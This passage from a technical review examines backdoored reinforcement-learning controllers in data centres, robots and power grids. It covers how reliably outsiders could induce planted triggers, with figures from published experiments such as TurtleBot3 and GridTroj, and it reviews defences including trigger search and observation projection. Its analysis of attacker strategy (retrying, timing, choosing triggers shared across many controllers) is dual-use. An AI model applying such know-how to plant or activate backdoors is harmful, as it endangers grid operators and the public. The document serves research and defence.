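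The probability that an attempt triggers the planted behaviour is q × s, where q is the chance that the trigger arrives intact and s is the attack success rate when it does. In the job-scheduling experiment, Yu and colleagues measured an s of about 97.5%, but they delivered the attacker's jobs in an unbroken row, so q was 1. Suppose other customers submit 20 jobs per second at random and the attacker's four jobs take 0.15 seconds to arrive. The chance that nobody else's job lands among them is e^(−20 × 0.15), or 5%, so the attack would work about one time in 20. If the four jobs arrived within 0.01 seconds, the chance of no interruption would be 82%.

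### What lowers it

An outsider cannot control some inputs, such as the temperature of a data centre's water supply when the outsider is a computing customer. Producing a trigger that includes such an input depends partly on chance, however much effort the outsider makes.

Other inputs are totals over many users. If 100 customers have independent and equally variable loads, the total has a standard deviation only ten times that of one customer. To raise the total by three of its standard deviations, one customer would have to raise their own load by 30 of its standard deviations, or 300 if there were 10,000 customers. The other customers' loads also keep fluctuating, so the total would vary around the outsider's target by about one standard deviation. Sensor noise adds a smaller random error.

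Delay matters most in slow plants. If a room has a first-order response to a change in load and completes 63% of it in 30 minutes, it takes 90 minutes, or 18 five-minute control steps, to reach 95%. The rest of the plant keeps changing in the meantime.

The controller also counteracts the outsider's push whenever the trigger involves a quantity that it regulates. In the simplest kind of feedback, a push that would have raised a temperature by D raises it by only D / (1 + K), where K measures how strongly the controller responds to a deviation. With K = 9, a tenth of the rise remains. Many controllers keep correcting until the deviation is gone, so the outsider gets only a brief one. The controller does not correct server power in this way. Corrections can also help an outsider, as the automated car's steady speed did on the ring road.

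A sequence trigger is harder to bring about because these difficulties apply at every step. If an outsider gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, they complete a six-step sequence 53% of the time.

### A printed patch and an untouched laser

The best physical evidence comes from *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, whose experiments used a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. The robot had to drive to a goal in a room with fixed obstacles. Each observation combined a camera image with 36 distances from a 360-degree laser scanner. The attacker could lay a printed patch on the floor along the route, which changed part of the image but not the laser readings. The planted behaviour was to turn left, turn right, drive straight ahead or stop.

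The researchers trained controllers in a simulator with two RL algorithms, PPO and TRPO, then tested them on the real robot from random starting orientations. They compared their method of planting the backdoor with three older ones: TrojDRL, BadRL and SleeperNets. The table gives percentages of trials.

| Planting method | PPO: reaches goal, no patch | PPO: planted behaviour, patch | TRPO: reaches goal, no patch | TRPO: planted behaviour, patch |
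|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean controller) | 91.1 | – | 93.4 | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6 | 34.5 | 82.5 | 43.9 |
| BadRL | 87.3 | 57.0 | 88.2 | 46.5 |
| SleeperNets | 88.7 | 21.3 | 87.9 | 11.9 |
| The researchers' own | 89.1 | 83.5 | 90.7 | 76.3 |

Even the best method failed about one time in six with PPO and one in four with TRPO. These rates cover only cases where the camera has seen the patch, so they exclude the chance that the robot takes a different route and misses it.

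The researchers don't report how many trials they ran, so it is hard to judge differences of about ten points between the two algorithms. They also give no figures for a clean robot that passes the patch. A clean robot turns and stops too, so some of the 11.9% for SleeperNets may be ordinary driving.

### Why the older methods did so much worse

In simulation, the older methods appeared to succeed almost every time. Kiourti and colleagues reported success rates of 99–100% for TrojDRL. Cui, Han and colleagues, in *BadRL*, reported 100% in four Atari games, and Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, reported 100% in six tasks that ranged from games to driving and trading.

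*SleeperNets* obtains its figure by writing the trigger into every observation of a normal run and calculating how likely the controller is to choose the planted action. In one task, the trigger overwrites some of a simulated car's laser sensor readings to show objects on all four sides. The task contains only one such object, so the trigger is infeasible. The trigger also uses a kind of input that the TurtleBot3's attacker couldn't alter.

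The TurtleBot3 researchers attribute the gap to this lack of control. The controller acts on the image and the laser readings together, so the same patch is part of a different observation each time the robot approaches it from another angle or passes another obstacle. A backdoor that responds to a fixed pattern may work with some laser readings and fail with others. Their method teaches the controller to respond to a range of patterns, which they argue makes it less sensitive to the laser readings. When they used a single fixed patch instead, the success rate with PPO fell from 83.5% to 43.4%.

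This result fits their explanation but doesn't establish it. A range of patterns would also help with changes in lighting and viewpoint, which clearly matter, since success fell to 56.7% when training left out simulated variation in how the patch looks. The training data had also paired the patch with many different laser readings, so the controller could have learned to ignore them. A direct test would be to hold the laser readings constant and see whether the older methods recover.

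Another possible explanation is that the older methods were mostly successful with controllers that choose from a short list of actions, whereas the TurtleBot3's controller outputs continuous speeds. In their later study of malicious simulators, Rathbun and colleagues adapted TrojDRL and SleeperNets to continuous actions and often got poor results even without a physical robot. The table gives success rates, in percent, from simulated tests. The BadRL range in the middle column is for a simplified version.

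| Method | Original tests | Later tests, short list of actions | Later tests, continuous actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | 99–100 | 16–99.8 | 5–66 |
| BadRL | 100 | 0.2–99 | – |
| SleeperNets | 100 | 100 | 0–99.8 |

In three of the continuous tasks, SleeperNets succeeded at most 7.5% of the time, even though an artificial flag marked the trigger perfectly. Its 21.3% success rate on the real robot may therefore reflect a backdoor that training failed to plant properly. Simulator success rates for the same TurtleBot3 controllers would have helped to test this, but the researchers don't report them.

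The 83.5% figure is more informative than the gap because it shows that a backdoor can work most of the time when the attacker controls only part of the observation, if whoever plants it prepares for variation in the rest.

### Mixed results on robot arms

Other physical tests have used robot arms, mostly with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *AttackVLA* (2025), two backdoors on a real arm succeeded 20% and 50% of the time, less often than in simulation. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), the trigger was an ordinary blue cup among the objects on the table. With the cup present, the arm carried out the attacker's complete task in 46 of 80 trials (57.5%) and failed at its own task in 72 (90%). It also failed in 32 of 80 trials (40%) without the cup, so the trigger raised the failure rate by about 50 percentage points.

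*TrustVLA* (2026) reports much higher rates. A purple block in view of the cameras activated a backdoor in 99–100% of cases when no defence was running. That figure measures how far the block lowers the arm's success at its task, not whether the arm performs a specific action. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) extends such tests to two industrial arms, with ten runs per condition. Ten runs are too few to establish high reliability, because even ten successes would be consistent with a true rate of 74%.

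The robot triggers are all objects, such as a patch on the floor, that stay where someone puts them. A customer who shifts a server load has to hold it there while other customers' loads fluctuate, so the robot results probably overstate how reliably an outsider could bring about a trigger in a plant.

### A model with two inputs

A small calculation shows how much less reliably an outsider can bring a trigger about when they control only some of its inputs. Suppose a trigger involves two independent, normally distributed inputs, each measured in standard deviations from its average, and is centred at 3 on both. The outsider can bring an input they control to 3 with a random error of 0.1, while an input that nobody controls varies as usual.

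With a tolerance of ±0.1, a steered input falls within range 68% of the time and an unsteered one 0.09% of the time. With a tolerance of ±0.3, the figures are 99.7% and 0.3%. The chance of activation at a given step is the product of the probabilities for the two inputs.

| Inputs steered | Tolerance ±0.1 | Tolerance ±0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| One | 0.0006 | 0.003 |
| Neither | 0.0000008 | 0.000009 |

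Inputs that an outsider can't control limit them more than imprecise steering does. Losing control of one input reduces the chance by a factor of several hundred, and even perfect steering of the remaining input would raise it only from 0.0006 to 0.0009. An outsider with poor control of both inputs does better. If the steering error were ten times larger, a full standard deviation on each input, the chances would be 0.006 and 0.06.

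A wider tolerance makes the trigger more reliable but causes more accidental activations. Widening it from ±0.1 to ±0.3 roughly doubles the chance of activation when the outsider steers both inputs, but makes accidental activation 11 times as likely. If five-minute steps are independent, the trigger would appear by itself about once every 13 months instead of once every 12 years. Most of the gain in reliability is reached by ±0.2, where the chance of activation is already 0.91 and the trigger appears by itself about once every 2.7 years.

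Whoever plants the backdoor could leave out the input that the outsider can't control. The chance of activation would then be 0.68 at a tolerance of ±0.1 and 0.997 at ±0.3. But a trigger with only one condition would also occur by chance much more often, about every four days at ±0.1 and every 28 hours at ±0.3. For an outsider who controls a single input, a trigger that is both reliable and rare would need a more extreme value, which is easier to notice, or a sequence, which is harder to carry out.

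Real inputs are seldom independent. With a correlation of 0.9 between the two, accidental activation at ±0.1 becomes about 160 times as likely, because high values tend to occur together. Whether this helps the outsider depends on why the inputs are correlated. If the first input drives the second, as server power drives the temperature of the air leaving the racks, then steering the first also moves the second, and the chance of activation rises from 0.0006 to about 0.1. If hot weather raises both, raising one does not affect the other. Operating records show the correlation but not always its cause, so they can make a trigger look easier to induce than it is.

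### Waiting and trying again

An attacker who isn't in a hurry may not need a reliable trigger. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^n,

which approaches 1 for any q above zero. At the rates measured on the TurtleBot3 with PPO, eight attempts would give TrojDRL a 95% chance of working at least once, and 13 would do the same for SleeperNets. In the two-input model with a tolerance of ±0.1, an outsider who steers both inputs needs five attempts.

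An outsider who steers only one input needs about 4,900 attempts. At five minutes per attempt, the outsider would have to hold that input three standard deviations above its average for 17 days. A customer who did this with a server load would have to pay for the computing, and the provider would have good reason to ask about it. The wider tolerance reduces the time to three and a half days.

Even a small risk of discovery changes the result. Suppose that each failed attempt has a probability d of exposing the attacker. The chance of succeeding before exposure is

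q / (q + (1 − q)d).

When d is 1% and the tolerance is ±0.1, an outsider who steers both inputs succeeds before being detected 99% of the time, while one who steers only one input does so 6% of the time. Monitoring therefore works best against triggers that are hard to induce, because the attacker has to try repeatedly.

Cui and colleagues raise the same concern about games, arguing that frequent triggering takes more effort and is easier to notice. They designed BadRL to use the trigger only when the planted action does the most damage. The trigger still appeared in 0.5–4.9% of observations in their tests, compared with 1.0–12.5% for TrojDRL. The Breakout trigger of Kiourti and colleagues took about 24 game states to make the player lose a life. An outsider who had to bring about each state separately, with a 90% chance each time, would complete the series only 8% of the time. One activation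 is often not enough to have an effect, so the number of attempts needed can be much higher than the formula suggests.

Repeated attempts also may not be independent. If the trigger needs a warm water supply, a thousand attempts in a cold week all fail for the same reason. A backdoor can also work in one controller and fail in another. Rathbun and colleagues used TrojDRL to plant one in three controllers for a simulated racing game and reported an average success rate of 73.0% with a standard deviation of 46.7 points. Three rates can have this average and standard deviation only if two are close to 100% and the third is near 19%. An attacker would not need to retry with the first two controllers, and retrying might never work with the third. Its 19% probably reflects how often the game required a turn in the planted direction anyway.

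The objection is more convincing when the outsider can see the input they don't control, because they can wait until it happens to be right and steer only the other one. In the model, with a tolerance of ±0.1, such a moment comes about every four days and an attempt then works 68% of the time, so three well-timed attempts are enough for a 95% chance of success. The outsider must act before the moment passes, which is difficult in a slow plant. Anyone can look up the outdoor temperature, but the temperature of a data centre's water supply is normally private, and keeping it private makes such timing harder.

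Retrying also works when each attempt looks like ordinary use. A driver who passes the same traffic signal every morning can try a manoeuvre hundreds of times a year with almost no effort or expense, and can see at once whether the light changed. A data centre customer usually can't see how the cooling responded, so wouldn't know when to stop. Retrying over a long period doesn't help an attacker who needs the effect at a particular hour, such as during a heatwave or peak electricity demand, because only the attempts made in that hour count.

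## Demand, prices and forecasts in power systems

A learned controller on the grid may measure loads, voltages and prices. Electricity customers and traders affect all three by using, buying and selling power, even if they have no access to the control network. No study has shown that real demand or bids can trigger a backdoor in a grid controller. The published backdoors in power systems rely on falsified data, while research on manipulating demand and prices concerns systems without backdoors.

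### Local and shared quantities

Grid measurements differ greatly in how many people influence them. *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) describes a network in which transmission lines carry power over long distances at high voltage and smaller distribution networks deliver it to customers. North America has three large transmission systems, and within each the frequency of the alternating current is almost the same everywhere. The frequency falls when demand exceeds supply, and automatic controls then raise generation until it recovers. A customer who wanted to move the frequency would have to outweigh everyone else's demand and overcome these controls. Voltage is more local because it depends partly on the loads along the same line.

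| Measured quantity | What determines it | Influence of one ordinary customer |
|---|---|---|
| A building's own consumption | The people and machines in it | Almost complete |
| Voltage near the end of a local line | Loads and solar panels along the line | Some, if the customer is large |
| Load on a neighbourhood substation | Hundreds or thousands of customers | Small |
| Wholesale price | Bids, offers and total demand | Negligible, but greater for a large trader |
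| Frequency | Supply and demand across the whole system | Negligible |
| Sunshine, wind and temperature | The weather | None |

Customers also tend to change their demand together, for example when a heatwave makes everyone switch on the air conditioning. If N customers each have a standard deviation of σ, and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the total has a standard deviation of

σ√( N(1 + (N − 1)ρ) ).

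If each customer's demand has standard deviation σ, the total demand of a million independent customers has a standard deviation of 1,000σ. A pairwise correlation of 0.01 raises this to about 100,000σ. Correlation therefore makes one customer's changes harder to detect in the total, and it makes unusual totals occur by chance more often than they would if customers were independent. For both reasons, total demand is a poor trigger for a single customer to use.

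A controller at the edge of the grid can measure both quantities that a building's occupants can change and quantities that they can't. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) studies a controller that charges and discharges one building's battery in CityLearn, a simulator based on recorded data from California homes. Of the 31 values the controller observes, 20 are weather readings, prices and forecasts of these. Only four describe the building itself: its consumption, its solar generation, the battery's charge and the net power it takes from the grid. The occupants could activate a trigger based on their own consumption just by using appliances. If the trigger also required a certain outdoor temperature, they would have to wait for it. In the two-input model, losing control of one input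 made activation several hundred times less likely.

A home's occupants have little reason to sabotage their own battery, and an attacker who wanted to affect the grid would need many batteries to malfunction together. If a supplier had sold the same backdoored controller to thousands of homes, a trigger based on each home's consumption would activate one copy at a time, whereas one based on grid frequency or the wholesale price could activate all of them at once. The triggers that one customer can most easily produce therefore tend to reach the fewest controllers.

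A grid can't rely on changes in customers' demand to cancel out when their equipment reacts to the same signal in the same way. PJM (2026), a US grid operator, reported that a large group of data centres unexpectedly switched to their own generators after a routine disturbance on its transmission lines in July. It was the largest such transfer in PJM's history, and such events have affected voltage and frequency across the whole eastern system. PJM doesn't describe the event as an attack or mention learned controllers.

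### The dispute over moving demand at scale

An attacker could also try to make many customers' equipment act together. In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) considered an attacker who hacks many internet-connected air conditioners and heaters and controls them as a group, called a botnet. Their simulations suggested that the botnet could cause local power cuts and, in the worst cases, large blackouts. They also found that an attacker could raise the cost of running the grid to benefit a few utilities.

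Huang and colleagues replied that existing protections would contain most of the damage. The earlier work had simulated the immediate change in frequency separately from the later overloading of lines, and it had left out some protective equipment. They combined the two effects in a model of a large North American system and included the delays before protective switches act. In their simulations, the strongest attacks could split the system into separate islands or cause it to disconnect some customers automatically. Those disconnections helped keep the generators running, so a system-wide blackout was very difficult to cause.

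*MaDIoT 2.0* (2022) challenges the assumption that protections are sufficient, because an attacker who knows the state of the grid can choose when and where to act. Maksud and Lakshminarayana (2025), in *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids*, simulated sudden increases in demand on a model that Britain's grid operator published. They note that grids are resilient to large changes in load because engineers design them to survive the loss of any one major component. Fast-acting batteries made the simulated grid even more resilient. But the model is based on a 2013 planning document and assumes a fixed level of inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency.

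Falling inertia is a reason to treat the reassuring results with caution. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) ranks attacks on demand among the most consequential threats to such systems. According to the report, attacks that adjust demand in response to measured frequency are especially dangerous when inertia is low, and low inertia is a lasting result of replacing conventional generators with sources such as solar and wind. Overall, the evidence suggests that someone who controlled enough devices could disturb a grid, but that a full blackout would be much harder to cause than the 2018 simulations implied.

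Protections against dangerous demand may not stop a trigger, because they act when frequency, voltage or current leaves its safe range, and a trigger could be an unusual but harmless pattern within that range. However, an attacker who can move demand across a whole region can do considerable harm without a backdoor. The protections would also limit the damage from a backdoored controller, since its planted action would affect the rest of the grid like any other change in load or generation.

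Unlike ordinary customers, botnet owners have to break into other people's devices. A company that manages thousands of vehicle chargers or home batteries for its customers has similar influence legitimately. According to Maksud and Lakshminarayana, the UK plans cybersecurity rules for organisations that control large loads, including charging firms.

### Prices and bids as triggers

Traders influence prices openly, and a price would be easier for them to use as a trigger than most plant measurements. In many wholesale markets, the operator accepts offers from the cheapest upwards until they meet demand, and the last accepted offer sets the price for everyone. This price is exact, with no sensor noise, and markets usually publish it, so a trader could see whether an attempt had produced the intended price. A data-centre customer, by contrast, can't see how the cooling responded.

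A trader would still find it difficult to produce a particular price. Extra demand may not change the price at all when plenty of cheap generation is available, but when supply is tight, the next offer can cost far more. The trader also doesn't know what competitors will bid. Many homes and businesses pay rates that their supplier fixes in advance, so a controller that receives only those rates would not respond to a trader's bids.

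Some evidence suggests that outsiders could shift prices through demand. Research on Manipulation of Market via IoT (MaMIoT), a variant of the botnet attack, used data from two major energy markets and found that small changes in demand could move prices predictably enough to benefit chosen traders. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* adds that attackers could exploit equipment that responds to prices automatically, turning a price change into a physical disturbance. Neither describes a backdoor, and a trader who can move prices can profit without one, so a price-triggered backdoor would be most useful to someone who wanted a physical effect.

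The closest backdoor experiments are still the simulated robot contests in Wang and colleagues' *BACKDOORL*, where an opponent's movements were the trigger. The paper mentions automated trading as another use of competitive reinforcement learning but doesn't test a backdoor there. Bids, like an opponent's movements, reach the victim through normal interaction. But a trading model usually receives the combined result of many participants' bids, whereas each robot faced a single opponent.

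Market participants may also influence training. *Adversarial poisoning attacks on reinforcement learning-driven energy pricing* (2022) studied a learned controller that sets prices for several microgrids (small local power networks). When a small fraction of the microgrids sent false data, the controller learned more slowly, and larger changes to the data made it operate at a loss. This attack had no trigger, but it shows that a market participant might have some access to both steps of a backdoor attack, planting and triggering.

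### A backdoor that obeyed the laws of physics

Bai, Wang and Li (2022), in *Physics-Constrained Backdoor Attacks on Power System Fault Localization*, planted backdoors in models that identify which transmission line has failed. A wrong answer could mislead the operators or automatic equipment that respond to the fault, although the model doesn't control the grid. The backdoor made the models report one chosen line out of 86 possible fault locations in a simulated 68-node grid. With 10% of the training data altered, all three types of model reported that line more than 98.4% of the time when the trigger was present. Their accuracy without the trigger fell by 0.04, 1.81 and 9.31 percentage points.

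"Physics-constrained" meant that the falsified data had to describe a state the grid could be in. Voltages and currents had to obey Ohm's law, power flows had to match the voltages, and every value had to stay within equipment limits. The data also had to pass the control room's check for bad measurements. In simplified form, this check estimates the grid's state x from the measurements z and examines the mismatch z − Hx, where the matrix H describes how measurements depend on the state. If an attacker changes the measurements by Hc, the estimated state shifts by c and the mismatch stays the same:

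(z + Hc) − H(x + c) = z − Hx.

The constraints were meant to make the trigger feasible, but the attacker still delivered it by falsifying measurements. Bai and colleagues don't report a separate check that the altered test data met every constraint.

The trigger used by Bai and colleagues may still have a physical counterpart. The model's inputs are computed by multiplying the change in voltage at each node by a matrix that describes how easily current flows between nodes. Away from a fault, each input is roughly the change in current that customers draw or generators supply at that node. In most of the experiments, the trigger altered the input for just one node, so a sudden change in load there could in principle have a similar effect on the input. Bai and colleagues don't test this or specify the unit of the trigger's size, so it is unclear whether any real load would be large enough.

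### GridTroj and the forecast chain

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Intention*, placed a backdoor earlier in the decision process. Their method, GridTroj, targets models that forecast the next day's output from sources such as solar panels and wind turbines. An optimiser uses the forecast to plan how a distribution network will operate, so a false forecast can lead to bad decisions even though the optimiser works correctly.

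They tested three planning tasks on four standard networks, with 200 scenarios for each combination. The first task adjusts voltage equipment, and its cost is the energy lost in the lines plus penalties for unsafe voltages. The second minimises the cost of buying and storing power, and the third combines both with electric vehicle charging. The table gives averages over the four networks. Excess cost is measured against the best plan possible with perfect forecasts, and violations are voltages more than 5% from normal.

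| Task | Excess cost, clean model (%) | Excess cost, GridTroj (%) | Violations, clean model (%) | Violations, GridTroj (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 11.0 | 87.3 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Economic dispatch | 1.3 | 18.5 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Combined task with vehicles | 3.1 | 27.8 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Compared with the clean model, the triggered backdoor raised total cost by about 69%, 17% and 24%. Unsafe voltages remained rare, so the main effect was financial. In one case examined in detail, the model predicted too much solar power. The batteries then held too little energy for the evening, and the network bought power at peak prices and reduced or interrupted charging for many vehicles. Without the option to reduce vehicle charging, the optimiser would have found no workable plan.

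Without the trigger, the backdoored models' average absolute error was 4–16% higher than a clean model's, a difference that an owner with no clean model to compare against could easily miss. GridTroj also caused more damage than an older backdoor method whose forecasts deviated further, so an owner can't judge the danger from the size of a forecast error alone. The attack was strongest on the best type of forecasting model, just as Yu and Liu's driving backdoor worked best in the network that generally drove best.

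Chen and colleagues don't report how the trigger affects a clean model, so the third condition of Kiourti and colleagues remains untested. They do compare GridTroj with an attack that falsifies the inputs of an unaltered model. That attack led to excess costs of 28.9%, 10.3% and 14.0%. The comparison suggests that the backdoor adds considerable harm, but it doesn't isolate the backdoor's contribution because the unaltered model was of an older type.

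### Whether real behaviour could produce the GridTroj trigger

The GridTroj trigger is a small change to the historical data that the forecasting model reads. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker makes this change through compromised devices or data links, so it is an active trigger in the sense of Jiang and colleagues, even though the altered values look ordinary. Two anomaly detectors did no better than guessing, and the altered data contained almost none of the obvious errors, such as solar power at night, that older methods sometimes produced.

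Even plausible data may be impossible for an outsider to produce. The owner of a solar plant can lower its output by switching panels off, but can't raise it above what the sunshine allows without another source, such as a battery behind the same meter. Nobody can change the wind to match a false reading. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* notes that in most experiments on backdoors in RL, attackers fully control the observations. GridTroj needs less control, since changing three of the data set's seven variables was enough, but an outsider would have to be able to change those three.

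An outsider would also struggle to reproduce the trigger precisely, because a separate model calculates it from the readings just before it instead of using a fixed pattern. The outsider would need those readings and would then have to make real output follow the calculated changes from one 15-minute interval to the next while the weather kept varying. The forecasting model reads up to seven days of history, and GridTroj usually places one change in each day, so an outsider would normally have to complete a whole series. However, a single change caused 80–95% of the full attack's excess cost, so an outsider might need to succeed only once.

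Chen and colleagues report neither the trigger's tolerance nor its natural activation rate, so these difficulties are hard to quantify. The most plausible outside attacker owns a solar plant or battery whose output is a separate input to the model. A household whose consumption is counted only in a regional total would have almost no chance of activating the trigger.

Chen and colleagues say they are the first to identify the threat of backdoors in power system operation. Bai and colleagues made a similar claim in 2022, and *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jean and Kuniyilh, 2026) reported a successful backdoor a month before GridTroj. Locating faults is part of operating a grid, so this earlier work counts against the claim. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that GridTroj is the first backdoor to target the whole chain from forecast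 to network operation.

Researchers have shown that attackers can corrupt load forecasts during training. *Data Poisoning* (2024), a review of threats to power grids, describes one experiment in which altered load and temperature data misled the forecasts even when detectors were running. In another, several participants trained a shared forecasting model without revealing their own data, and some submitted corrupted updates. If customers' devices take part in such training, a single customer could help both plant and trigger a backdoor.

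### False readings without a backdoor

The CityLearn study shows how much harm an attacker who can falsify the readings can do to an unaltered controller. Broda-Milian and colleagues call this a load-altering attack because the false readings make the battery controller change the building's demand. With an inducible trigger, real demand would cause the controller's action rather than result from it.

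The table gives results for a controller that chooses among 20 levels of charging and discharging. A value of 1 means the same performance as a building with no learned controller, and lower is better. Ramping measures how abruptly demand changes.

| Attack on the readings | Electricity consumption | Daily peaks | Ramping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.09 |
| Aims for any wrong action | 0.93 | 1.01 | 1.33 |
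| Aims for the worst action | 3.27 | 2.93 | 17.46 |

Attacks that aimed for any wrong action changed about 99% of the controller's choices but did little harm, because many of the new actions were close to the original ones. Attacks that aimed for the worst action more than tripled consumption but required obvious changes, such as shifting temperature readings by several degrees. A stealthier attack that passed a statistical test raised consumption by nearly 10% in a controller that could choose any charging level. Attacks that passed the same test raised consumption by only about 3% in the controller with 20 levels.

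These results give a baseline for judging the objection that an attacker who can falsify readings doesn't need a backdoor. In the stealthy case, the attacker could read the controller's internal parameters and alter most of its inputs at every step but did only modest damage, so a backdoor could still add harm. Random noise in the readings had no significant effect on the controller with 20 levels, which suggests that ordinary fluctuations wouldn't much harm a clean controller either. Deliberate changes in demand could be more harmful than noise, but the study didn't test them.

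Broda-Milian and colleagues found that the stealthy readings resembled genuine ones as a whole, but their hour-to-hour changes were clearly different because the attack altered each observation separately. A household that produced a trigger by running real appliances would leave no such mismatch, since the readings and the changes between them would all be genuine.

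## Testing and protecting a controller against realizable triggers

Even when there are no false readings to detect, an owner can test the controller before installation for conditions that make it misbehave, or limit the damage that misbehaviour could do. Knowing which triggers are realizable narrows the search and shows which protections would have any effect.

### Searching only where triggers can occur

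Nobody can test every observation that a controller accepts. The data-centre controller has about 80 inputs, and dividing each into just ten bands gives about 10^80 combinations. Nearly all of these are physically impossible, and a tester can skip those without missing any trigger that an outsider could cause.

The simplest way to avoid testing observations that the plant cannot produce is to choose the external inputs v, such as server load and weather, and have a simulator calculate what the controller would measure. Every observation then comes from a state that the simulated plant can reach while the controller is acting. Some runs should start from failures or manual operation, to include states that the controller would normally avoid.

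The tester then ranks the external inputs by how easily outsiders can change them. Any customer can change the server load, so the tester varies it thoroughly, but samples only typical weather because nobody can control it. Ten load levels at each of six steps give a million load sequences. Running each under 100 combinations of weather and water temperature takes 100 million short simulations, which a fast simulator could handle. At each step, the tester compares the controller's action with a conventional controller's and investigates large differences, since a planted action may do no visible harm during a test.

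The tester should also draw inputs from the full range of what outsiders could do, not just from what they usually do. In the job-scheduling experiment of Yu and colleagues, the first trigger appears by chance about once in 70 million windows of four jobs. If a tester drew job sizes evenly from five standard deviations below the average to five above, it would appear about once in 450,000 windows. The tester would then need about 1,350 simulated runs of 1,000 jobs for a 95% chance of producing the trigger, instead of more than 200,000.

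A search limited to feasible states misses triggers that require spoofed sensor readings. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, planted a backdoor in the game Breakout whose trigger is a missing tile in the wall. The gap looks ordinary, but the game's mechanics never produce it, so a tester who only played the game would never see it. An owner whose sensors can be spoofed therefore needs a separate search that overwrites those sensors' readings. The search of feasible states can also miss a feasible trigger if the simulator leaves out some of the plant's physics. The owner can't rely on a simulator from the controller's supplier, because a malicious supplier could have tampered with both.

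A defender can also start from the harm and work backwards. *Physical Backdoor Trigger Activation of Autonomous Vehicle using Reachability Analysis* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calculates the traffic states from which one driver could bring about the crash trigger on a single-lane road. Its target is any state in which the planted acceleration would soon cause a collision. A defender could use the same target without knowing the trigger or whether a backdoor exists. The paper also suggests training controllers to keep traffic in states from which no driver could reach a trigger. However, its calculation involves only three variables, and the computation required by the standard method rises steeply above about five.

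### Plan2Cleanse

*Plan2Cleanse*, published in May 2026, automates the search for triggers that unfold over time. In its main tests, it searches over the actions or reports of another participant, such as an opposing robot or a phone on a mobile network. It needs a simulator but no access to the controller's internal values or training data.

The method is Monte Carlo tree search, a planning technique best known from programs that play Go. The search tries an action for the other participant, simulates the controller's response, and continues from the resulting state. It scores a sequence of T steps by how badly the controller does,

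Q = −(r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(T−1) r_T),

where r is the controller's reward at each step and γ, a number no greater than 1, sets how much later steps count. Some new actions come from the whole range of possibilities, and others from the region around the best action so far. Each branch of the tree keeps its highest score instead of its average, because a trigger may be one harmful sequence among thousands of harmless ones. The program then replays the best candidates to check that they work reliably.

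*PolicyCleanse* (2022), an earlier method, trains a separate model to provoke the controller. The table gives the percentage of searches that found at least one trigger within 1,000 simulated episodes.

| Backdoored controller | Random search | *PolicyCleanse* | *Plan2Cleanse* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, four-legged robot | 58.6 | 59.5 | 94.6 |
| Race, two-legged robot | 3.0 | 60.9 | 99.7 |
| Mobile network, trigger nearly always works | 1.3 | 94.9 | 93.6 |
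| Mobile network, trigger sometimes works | 2.0 | 48.4 | 90.6 |
| Mobile network, trigger rarely works | 1.5 | 12.1 | 73.5 |

The search found no triggers in clean controllers. Its advantage is greatest for backdoors that rarely respond to their triggers, although these are also the least useful to an attacker. It also needed fewer simulated steps per trigger than the older method, averaging 46 instead of 765 for the two-legged robot and 384 instead of 1,296 for the four-legged one.

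These results probably overstate how well the search would work in a plant. The backdoor behaviour was mostly easy to recognise, such as a robot falling over or a phone losing its connection, whereas a backdoor that wasted a little electricity would barely change the score. In most tasks the search looked only ten steps ahead, which is less than an hour for a data-centre controller. According to the paper, the search can also miss rare triggers, so finding nothing doesn't prove that a controller has no backdoor.

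The backdoor was harder to detect when phones were close to a base station, because strong signals hid its effect. Spare capacity could hide a backdoor in the same way, since it limited the harm in the job-scheduling experiment. Testers should therefore also run the simulated plant near its limits.

*Plan2Cleanse* can also intervene during operation. When the other participant's action resembles a known trigger, the program simulates alternatives and replaces the controller's action with the best one. This raised the two-legged robot's win rate from 34.7% to 53.3%. Each decision took about 26 milliseconds in the mobile network, while a cooling controller has minutes to make one. But the program intervenes only against triggers that the search has already found.

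### Projecting observations onto clean operation

*Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposed a defence that doesn't require finding the trigger. The defence removes from each observation anything that doesn't vary during clean operation.

Suppose two thermometers in the same air stream always agree. On a graph with one reading on each axis, clean observations lie on a diagonal line. If an attacker changes the readings to 20 and 26 °C, the defence moves this point to the nearest point on the line, where both thermometers read 23 °C. This removes the mismatch that formed the trigger.

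With more inputs, the line becomes a subspace. The owner runs the controller where no attacker can interfere, collects observations, and calculates their covariance matrix. Its eigenvectors are the independent directions in which the observations vary, and each eigenvalue λ is the amount of variation in one direction. The owner keeps the d directions with the most variation as the safe subspace E. During operation, the controller receives only the part of each observation that lies in E. If s is the true observation and f is the attacker's change, then

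Proj(s + f) = Proj(s) + Proj(f),

and the last term is zero if f is at right angles to E.

The proof assumes that this is true of every trigger. It also assumes that the controller behaves optimally on clean observations, that its actions change only gradually as observations change, and that observations stay within certain bounds. The total reward lost, compared with an optimal controller, is then at most

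(L / (1 − γ)²) × √(λ_(d+1) + … + λ_D) + ε,

where D is the number of inputs, L limits how sharply the controller's actions can change, and γ is the weight on future rewards. The square root measures the clean variation that the projection discards. The error ε comes from estimating E with limited data, and halving it takes four times as many clean samples.

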